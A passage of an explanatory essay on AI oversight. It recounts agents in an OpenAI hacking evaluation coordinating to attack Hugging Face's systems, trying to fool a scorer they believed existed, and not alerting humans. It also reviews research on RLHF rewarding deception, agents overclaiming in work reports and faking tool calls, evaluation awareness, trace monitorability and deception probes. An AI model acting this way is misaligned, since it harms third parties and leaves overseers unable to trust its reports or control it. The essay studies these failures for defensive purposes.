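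OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company. OpenAI also claims that a review system used in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That claim deserves more caution, because it is flattering and based on what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments.

OpenAI says it will now define which teams must help respond to such incidents and who can decide to stop the agents. It expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of receiving an alert that it is a false alarm. The teams therefore don't have to agree on what the agents are doing before pausing them. But OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of a monitor picking up the activity, so the pause could come an hour after the activity is detected. At the average rate of the Hugging Face attack, the agents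 would take about 160 more actions in that hour.

### What the agents took their situation to be

The agents acted on their own models, which their reasoning traces partly reveal. Their main false belief concerned the scoring. An ExploitGym agent has to break into a target program using one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

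The agents soon found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so these flags would have received full marks. The agents' mistake was understandable, because their instructions also said they would fail if they used another approach. They knew they were in a test (an example of evaluation awareness), but they did not know how OpenAI would mark it.

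The agents shared this belief, so their models were consistent with each other but wrong. They organised large projects to fool a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer operated. The investigators could not work out why some agents thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the target programs.

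OpenAI gives a different motive, saying that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. These classifiers ranked the scorer as the main motive for around 60 percent, and solutions or other agents' transcripts for roughly 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

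It matters which account is right because they call for different remedies. If the agents wanted solutions, a company could reduce the temptation by keeping solutions where no agent would expect to find them. If they were worried about the scorer, knowing that nobody was checking their transcripts would have given them less reason to attack. But once told, they could have submitted their flags at once, which would have given OpenAI perfect scores and a badly wrong picture of what its models could do.

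The false belief in the agents' process model explains only part of the attack. Breaking into another company's systems would have been wrong even if a scorer had been reading every transcript, and many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

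In July, before the investigators published these findings, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The quoted reasoning shows that at least some agents did know. It is less certain how common such reasoning was, because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to search more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not rule out that it had given them a misleading picture.

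The agents also knew things that OpenAI's leaders needed to know, but did not pass them on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but none did. In some cases the agent reasoned that reporting wasn't its task, and in others it saw no way to report. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents were likely to read them. A direct channel to OpenAI's staff might have helped a little, but most agents never considered alerting a human.

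### How the agents coordinated with one another

Hundreds of agents were working on the same servers, and they began to have the problems of any group of controllers with overlapping responsibilities. Messages from the agent that started the main board had prompted others to join in, but that agent thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

Agents spread mistakes as well as discoveries through the board. Their environments occasionally crashed and restarted. One agent decided on very little evidence that this happened at regular intervals, predicted the next crash and told others to prepare. The prediction was wrong, and other agents quickly rejected the idea. They could correct this mistake because each could see when its own environment restarted. They had no such feedback about how OpenAI scored a test, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer.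 Agents tried to get round this by leaving behind programs that would report on the scorer, but these revealed only fragments of how it worked.

Feedback that did arrive could also mislead the agents. After Hugging Face had shut them out, one agent received an error message from a service it had been using. The agent took this to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

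To avoid interfering with one another, the agents adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO. These worked only if the other agents saw them in time. One agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and treated silence as consent. Another had issued a HOLD but found that something had still changed material it was about to use. It suspected a reckless or hostile agent and decided to change the material back.

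On 13 July an agent mistakenly posted a message under another's name and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and together sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature could show who had sent a message, but not whether the sender was right about the state of the servers. Signatures also helped only if readers checked them. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that asked itself whether to verify a signature, apparently didn't, and carried out the instruction anyway.

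## When the overseen system influences what its overseer sees

When AI developers train a system on people's ratings, the training discourages the mistakes that raters notice but not the ones they miss. The remaining errors therefore tend to be ones the overseer can't see, and more ratings of the same kind may not reveal them. The error in a drifting gauge is easier to find. It doesn't depend on what the operator would notice, so a second instrument will usually expose it.

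Suppose that system A succeeds at 80 percent of its tasks and shows every failure. System B succeeds at only 60 percent, but a share h of its failures look like successes. An overseer who rates what is visible gives A a score of 80 percent and B a score of

0.6 + 0.4h

B scores higher once h exceeds 0.5. If h is 0.75, B appears to succeed 90 percent of the time, but a third of those apparent successes are failures.

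The overseer has about an 80 percent chance of finding B ahead with 25 ratings of each system, and about a 97 percent chance with 100. Averaging more ratings makes the overseer surer of the wrong choice here, although it would help if the only problem were a noisy gauge. A few thorough checks would help more. If an expert who always recognises a hidden failure re-examined ten of B's apparent successes, the chance of finding no failure would be (2/3)^10, or less than 2 percent.

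An overseer who knew h could also correct the score. If a system appears to succeed in a share a of its tasks, its true success rate is

(a − h) / (1 − h)

For B this gives (0.9 − 0.75) / 0.25, or 60 percent. But an overseer who guessed that h was 0.5 would get 80 percent and think B as good as A. If h were 1, every system would score 100 percent, and no correction could recover the true figures.

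### Appearance, testing and concealment

Training can make a system look better than it is because it selects for behaviour that looks good to raters. This can happen even if nobody intends to mislead anyone and the system has no representation of its raters.

A model may also behave differently under test because it reacts to something that is common in tests and rare in ordinary use. The results then accurately describe its behaviour in the tests, but not in ordinary use.

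The third possible cause is deliberate concealment, in which a system acts to keep the overseer from finding something out. Only this cause requires intent. All three can produce the same false statement that a task is finished, so an overseer can't identify the cause from the statement alone.

The repair depends on whether the system is concealing something deliberately. Letting raters see more can weaken the selection for work that only looks good, and drawing tests from ordinary work can narrow the gap between how the system behaves in tests and in practice. Against deliberate concealment, an overseer needs evidence that the system can't alter.

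### Human feedback under partial observability

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the model to score well on those predictions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this process learns when the people see only part of what happened.

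In their setting, an AI system produces a sequence of events s, whose true value to the evaluator is G(s). The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log, and has a belief B(s | o) about how likely each sequence is, given that log. The apparent value of the log is the average under this belief:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

When comparing two logs, the evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability

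1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(o) − V(o′))))

where β is a positive number that sets how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking log. With enough comparisons, these probabilities reveal the difference in apparent value between any two logs. Standard RLHF then treats apparent value as true value and trains the system to maximise it.

For each sequence, Lang and colleagues define two errors, where V is the apparent value of the log that the sequence produces:

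- **Overestimation**: E⁺ = max(0, V − G)
- **Underestimation**: E⁻ = max(0, G − V)

They use these errors to compare a policy, the rules by which a system chooses its actions, with a reference policy. The policy shows deceptive inflation if its average E⁺ and average V are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average E⁻ and average G are both lower. Neither definition depends on the system's intent.

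Overjustification can do harm even though it gives the evaluator a more accurate picture. For example, a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning. If the student fills the hour with details of that work instead, the adviser is better informed, but the student gets less out of the meeting.

The main theorem compares the truly best policy, which maximizes average G, with the policy RLHF prefers, which maximizes average V. If neither policy maximizes both, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The RLHF policy then has a higher average V and a lower average G than the truly best policy, so its average V − G is larger. Since V − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, the RLHF policy must have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher V is deceptive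 inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower G is overjustification.

Suppose A and B are the only policies available, h is 0.75, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. Moving from A to B lowers the average G from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises the average V from 0.8 to 0.9. The average E⁺ rises from 0 to 0.3, so B shows deceptive inflation.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that RLHF has unlimited comparisons, and that the evaluator chooses by the formula above without knowing the system's policy. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't choose this way, but expect people's mistakes to make matters at least as bad. They also assume that the system affects the log only through its actions and can't tell the evaluator how things went. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the reports that agents write about their own work, which are an important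 way to influence the evaluator. It also doesn't estimate how large the harm will be.

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. In one example, an assistant that installs software can keep an error message out of the log, so a trusting evaluator rewards hidden failures. In another, a silent log is normal after a successful installation, and an evaluator who distrusts silence rewards the assistant for producing long logs, which the evaluator would rather not read.

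Lang and colleagues then gave the training process a correct model of a simulated evaluator's beliefs. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four test cases, while the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback was compatible with more than one answer. They call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and it corresponds to the case where h is 1. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

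### Modelling what the evaluator believes

The correction requires a probability for every possible sequence of events, and nobody forms such a belief about a log with thousands of lines. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs by features instead, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. If the evaluator believes that feature i is present in observation o to the degree εᵢ(o), and gives that feature the value Rᵢ, the rating is

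Σ εᵢ(o) × Rᵢ

In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand on video. They sometimes thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and their approval trained the robot to put its hand there. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have interpreted the approval as approval of grasping.

Suppose an evaluator rates one clip 10, believing that the hand only grasped the ball. Grasping is then worth 10, whatever the hand really did. The evaluator rates another clip 6, believing that the hand grasped the ball and scratched the table, so a scratch is worth −4. If the camera never showed the table, the evaluator would never believe there was a scratch, and its value could not be inferred from the ratings. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when feedback determines every value that matters. This holds if the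 evaluator's beliefs together span all the combinations of features that can occur.

Nobody has a list of an evaluator's features, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute model can work without one if a linear translation turns the model's features into the evaluator's and preserves the evaluator's beliefs. Their work is theoretical. They suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, but this is untested. One difficulty is that the substitute has to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes. A model that correctly represented the hand as only in front of the ball would poorly represent the beliefs of an evaluator who thought otherwise.

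Even with a perfect belief model, the developers would learn only that the evaluator values grasping. To reward grasping, they must also know when the hand has really grasped the ball. The evaluator lacks that information, but the AI system may have it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train an AI system to report what it knows when its overseers can't check the answer. They imagine an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and the AI carries out the actions whose forecast footage looks best to people. Some actions could make the camera show a diamond when there isn't one in the vault.

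If the predictor can forecast footage from a camera that somebody has tampered with, it presumably represents the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an added part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers training a reporter to answer questions using the information inside a predictor, a model that predicts video footage. It describes two reporters that training might produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree on every question that people can answer correctly, so training on those questions can't favour one over the other. If people label some examples wrongly, training favours the human simulator,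 because it reproduces their mistakes.

The predictor and the overseer have process models of the same vault, built from different variables. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's introduction to the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The table lists some of the proposals and Christiano and colleagues' objections to them.

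| Proposal | Why it might produce a direct translator | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person run the vault and label what they did | The operator knows things that an onlooker would miss | A reporter could simulate a better-informed human and still fail on what no human understands |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | People could label harder cases | Training a predictor may produce knowledge more cheaply than assistants can explain it |
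| Penalise complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation could be more complex still if the predictor is very large |
| Penalise computing time | A translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating a human may be cheap enough on the training questions |
| Penalise answers that don't fit together across cases | A simulator treats each case separately | A reporter could learn to look consistent too |

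Christiano and colleagues find the penalty on computing time more promising than the proposals they considered before it, because a well-chosen set of questions might make honest translation the faster method. They also recommend using several independent sensors, but don't want to rely on adding more sensors as the AI gets better at planning around them.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects a proposal as soon as it can describe one plausible case in which the proposal fails. This is a sensible standard for a system that must not fail, but it doesn't show how often real training would produce a human simulator. A proposal rejected this way could still work on most systems.

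### Evaluators misled after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of RLHF on human evaluators. The study used two small models that are now very old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. For each task, people judged the model's outputs from before and after training on 250 questions. The 35 readers had three minutes for each judgement, and the 10 programmers had ten minutes.

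Training raised people's approval rate for the model's outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table shows how people's judgements changed. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
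| Reading, a program trained to judge these answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, a program trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers among the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators weren't trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself instead, the model improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

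Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the reading experiment's code. The code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The programs that supplied the reward never received the passages, so they could assess whether an argument sounded good but could not check it.

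Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model, full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model and the other changes therefore seem to explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the human study or test corrected versions of the other two settings.

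The original figures show that people accept many wrong answers from a model that training has made persuasive. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, since a model that can't find the right answer can learn little except how to sound right. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but their result suggests the effect may be small where a model can earn the same reward by being correct.

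### Agents that misreport their own work

When a task is long and tedious, doing it takes more effort than claiming to have done it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve recent models on such tasks. Each agent had to review a collection of files, such as a company's billing code, and describe the scope of its review. Every collection was small enough for the agent to read in full. The researchers checked the transcript for which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

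Even by this lenient standard, agents left out at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. If an incomplete review counts as a failure, this corresponds to an h of about 0.8, well above the point at which B overtakes A.

The next table shows the consequences for an overseer who assumes a review is complete unless the agent reports otherwise. It covers five of the models, with 100 runs each.

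| Model | Reviews that covered every file | Reviews that appeared complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 87% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 75% |

This overseer could not tell GPT-5.6-luna from GPT-5.6-sol, although one covered every file almost twice as often as the other. It would also prefer GPT-5.6-luna to Claude Opus 5, which did more complete reviews but admitted more of its gaps.

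Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, while agents that covered every file missed 32.4 percent. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8 percent, but their users knew about the gap.

The study only compares what an agent reported with what its transcript shows, so it needs no assumption about intent. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewarded reports that looked complete, or that the training tasks were so easy that doing the work and claiming to have done it always occurred together. Their experiment can't test either explanation, but they note that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

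OpenAI has reported reducing o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading account in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. The training clearly wasn't enough for these tasks, though it may have helped, since nobody knows how those models would have behaved without it. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents increased the number of complete reviews, but every model tested this way still failed to disclose the gap in at least 83 percent of its incomplete ones.

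These rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse than they should.

In ordinary use, false reports seem to be less common but far from rare. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. The work was real, but the agent had sent it to the wrong place, so the changes the user was waiting for had not arrived.

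*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies agent failures that users described online, and 10.3 percent of the reports involve an agent misrepresenting what it had done. Counts of such complaints understate the problem because users who believe an agent's false account have no reason to complain about it.

Yang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that overseers can reduce the problem. They built a detector that breaks a report into separate claims and compares each with records made before the agent wrote the report. The detector found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same AI model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent, and 79 percent of those it flagged were unfaithful. The detector works because it adds a different kind of feedback, as does the expert who re-examines ten of B's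 apparent successes. It can't check claims that the records don't cover, and the researchers excluded such claims from the score.

### Evaluation awareness

Some recent models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports scores above 0.75 in a study of 12 models and 13 benchmarks. It also cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which nine leading models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

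*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the internal activity of six open-weight models. In all six, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7. A model may have this information without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* reports that models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1 percent of the time, so an overseer can't conclude that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one.

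Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 5 percent of ordinary tasks, recognises 80 percent of tests, and behaves well whenever it recognises one. The tests will then show a rate of

5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%

Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 1 percent but bring the overseer no closer to the 5 percent.

This calculation assumes that recognising a test completely changes the model's behaviour, which an AUROC score can't show. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and attacked anyway. Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in practice, if it takes a risk only because it believes the situation isn't real.

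Observing ordinary use avoids much of this uncertainty. The reports that Yang and colleagues checked came from people's normal work, so the misreporting they found can't be just a reaction to an artificial test. Smyth and colleagues used neutral prompts to make their tests harder to recognise. If models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the rates Smyth and colleagues measured would be too low.

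### Evidence of deliberate concealment

An agent that says it has read a file it never opened may simply be producing the kind of report that training rewarded. A stronger case for intent needs evidence that the agent acted to affect what someone would believe. The Hugging Face incident provides some, because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and some tried to change what it would see. Smyth and colleagues cite the outside investigators' finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, entries that misrepresent what an agent did with its software tools.

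That is about 7 percent of the transcripts, but the test was too unusual to show how often agents conceal things in ordinary work. The finding exposes a weakness in checking reports against transcripts, because a faked entry would appear to support a false report. The check is much stronger if a separate system keeps the records and the agent can't write to it.

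## Reasoning traces and internal probes as feedback

An overseer can learn what an agent did from records of its actions, but much less about why. To correct a belief about an agent's aims, the overseer needs evidence closer to the agent's computation.

The two main sources of feedback are the model's reasoning trace and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. An overseer can treat both as measuring instruments. Like other instruments, each responds to some things and not others, misses some cases, raises some false alarms and can drift out of calibration.

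### What traces leave out

A trace is faithful if it mentions whatever influenced the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace did so in only 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

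Those two models are now old. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, and their rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Some of that spread may come from the judging method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so an overseer who sees only the answers misses most of the acknowledgements.

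When a reasoning trace mentions a hint, the hint probably influenced the answer, but an overseer learns little from a trace that doesn't mention it. An overseer who relied on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces to detect when it used hints would have missed three in four cases.

### Why an incomplete trace can still be useful

These results look worse for oversight than they are because the hints were simple. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning. On that view, any reasoning that requires the scratchpad should leave evidence in the trace.

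METR tested this on mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve. It supplied clues to the answers, some of which took work to decipher. One clue was an email exchange that gave the answer as four more than the solution to a brainteaser. METR collected 21,272 traces in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out some reasoning. The model plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them.

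METR also gave another AI model the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. This detector caught 99.3 percent of the cases in which the model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of honest solutions. It caught about 99 percent even with clues so simple that the model didn't need a trace to use them. A reader can sometimes tell from an unfaithful trace that the model didn't work the answer out, as in METR's invented example of a trace that credits the answer to divine inspiration.

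The detector's success may not carry over fully to ordinary use. The models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt that made them use the clues reliably, and this may also have made them mention the clues more. However, Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. These models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at a rate well above baseline, but the rate was close to baseline when the hint required computation.

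*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why difficult reasoning has to appear in the text. Most language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in a late layer can't go back to an earlier one except by becoming part of the text, which the model then reads from the first layer. So a long enough chain of steps must pass through the trace. On easier tasks, models may also write out their reasoning from habit, which is useful to an overseer but less dependable.

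This argument has gaps, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. The written reasoning could be only the harmless part, and some dangerous actions may need very little reasoning. A trace can reveal a plan to cheat, as it did when investigators found in the traces why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but a trace that shows no such plan is weak evidence that none exists.

### How traces lose their value

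Overseers therefore need to know about monitorability, which is how well a monitor can work out a model's behaviour from what it can see. Korbak and colleagues describe four ways it could decline:

- **More reinforcement learning**: a model rewarded only for correct answers may drift away from readable English.
- **Training on the trace itself**: if developers reward traces for looking good, the model may learn to produce traces that don't match how it reaches its decisions.
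- **Indirect pressure**: training a model to give answers that look good can also change its traces, because the same weights produce both.
- **New architectures**: a model that can do long chains of reasoning in its activations has less need to write them down.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes an easy-to-run check for such drift, in which a language model scores traces on legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). This could catch traces that become garbled or too brief, but a misleading trace would still score well if it were fluent and looked complete.

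The hint tests can also become less informative if a model seldom follows the hints, because researchers then have few cases in which to check whether its trace mentions them. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* defends the tests, but quotes an Anthropic report that they were less informative for Claude Opus 4, which used the hints much less than earlier models did.

In September 2026, as it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test. After Astra performs a task, a second model answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI varies what the second model can see and scores it on both misses and false alarms.

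| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| The trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| The actions and final answer | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row came from traces that were short, nearly empty or empty. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, much of the gap closed, but in two tests it remained even for longer traces. In one of these, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions, but the trace gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. The higher score for actions is partly an improvement, because Astra's final answers cited such influences more often in two tests. In another test, Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding confidential figures it was smuggling out.

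Astra can also do many more tasks without a trace. OpenAI cites tests by AISI suggesting that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold. This makes METR's experiment less reassuring, because Astra might be able to silently use a clue that the models of 2025 had to work out in writing. OpenAI also found that Astra is much better at controlling its trace when told to and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but found no sign that it can hide reasoning that a task requires.

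OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra gained this control. It is fairly confident that it did no significant direct training on the traces, and quite confident that changes in architecture weren't responsible. Architecture may still matter for later models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. They worried mainly that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

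OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests showed that Astra respected safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but Astra is also harder to monitor. If the flags depended partly on traces, some of the drop could come from Astra writing less in them. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely on the trace.

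### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follows a common recipe for one that detects deception. The researchers start with 306 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same true fact, but one begins with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be dishonest. They run the texts through the model and record its activations at one layer as a list of numbers, x. They then fit a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, so that

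score = w · x + b

is high for the dishonest texts and low for the honest ones. To use the probe on a new response, they calculate the score at every token and average the results. An overseer also has to choose a threshold for the alarm. A lower threshold catches more deception but also raises more false alarms.

The probe has learned whatever separates the two sets of training texts, which may not be deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that the training data for some "deception" probes teach them to detect false statements instead. Such a probe could miss an agent that misleads by omission, like the agents that reported on a review without mentioning the files they had skipped. It could also flag a model that says false things while playing a character, without trying to mislead anyone. The paper tests eight earlier probes on role-played characters whose statements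 contradict the facts, and reports failures.

Probes vary a lot in how well they detect deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a known deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using role-play scenarios. The probe caught 86.7 percent of deceptive responses at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe on agents carrying out tasks. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, was 0.979, higher than the Llama probe's 0.963. But it caught only 56.8 percent of deceptive cases at a 2 percent false-alarm rate, and 18.9 percent at 1 percent. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so an overseer who can't investigate many alarms also needs to know how the probe performs at a strict threshold.

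*AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn rather than per session. At 1 percent per turn, a harmless session of 50 turns would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent. The researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini, the agent being judged, through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations. This method can check an agent whose internals are closed to outsiders, but it can't reveal anything that Gemini computed and left out of the transcript.

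Probes also need recalibrating when the model changes, since their weights are fitted to the activations of one version. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90 percent on versions of those larger models trained to reason. It also found up to nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception. A probe that relies on one of them might stop working if an update made the model use another.

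### Looking for a planted objective

A probe can find only the kind of thing its designers thought to look for, but an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model. To study this harder problem, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret objective. They trained it to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during RLHF, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to cater to those biases and hide that it was doing so. They then tested whether teams of auditors could discover the objective from the model's inputs and outputs alone or with access to its internals.

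When researchers plant an objective in a model, they can check an audit against a known answer, which they never have with an ordinary model. But an objective that arose by accident in training could be vaguer or leave fainter signs, so a method that finds planted objectives might still miss it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, later examined this model with a new instrument, the Jacobian lens. It translates activations into words that the model is inclined to write, either now or later. The researchers first measure how a small change in the activations at a given layer affects the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J. For a new set of activations h, they calculate

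word scores = W × (J × h, rescaled)

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for the next token. The words with the highest scores are the reading. Nobody has to choose a concept in advance or supply labelled examples.

On Marks and colleagues' model, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", while neither appeared for a comparison model without the planted objective. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective and checked for those two words. Most of the other top words were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant". An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to notice the two odd words and guess what they meant, probably without a version of the model that lacked the objective for comparison.

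The lens also picked up signs of deception that no one had planted. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, it inserted a fake one and presented it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens's readings before the model wrote anything about deception.

Gurnee and colleagues also have evidence that the model uses what the readings detect. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive, the readings included "fake" and "fictional", a sign of evaluation awareness. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the activations associated with such words, it attempted blackmail in 13. An ordinary probe lacks such evidence, because it may detect information that the model contains but never uses.

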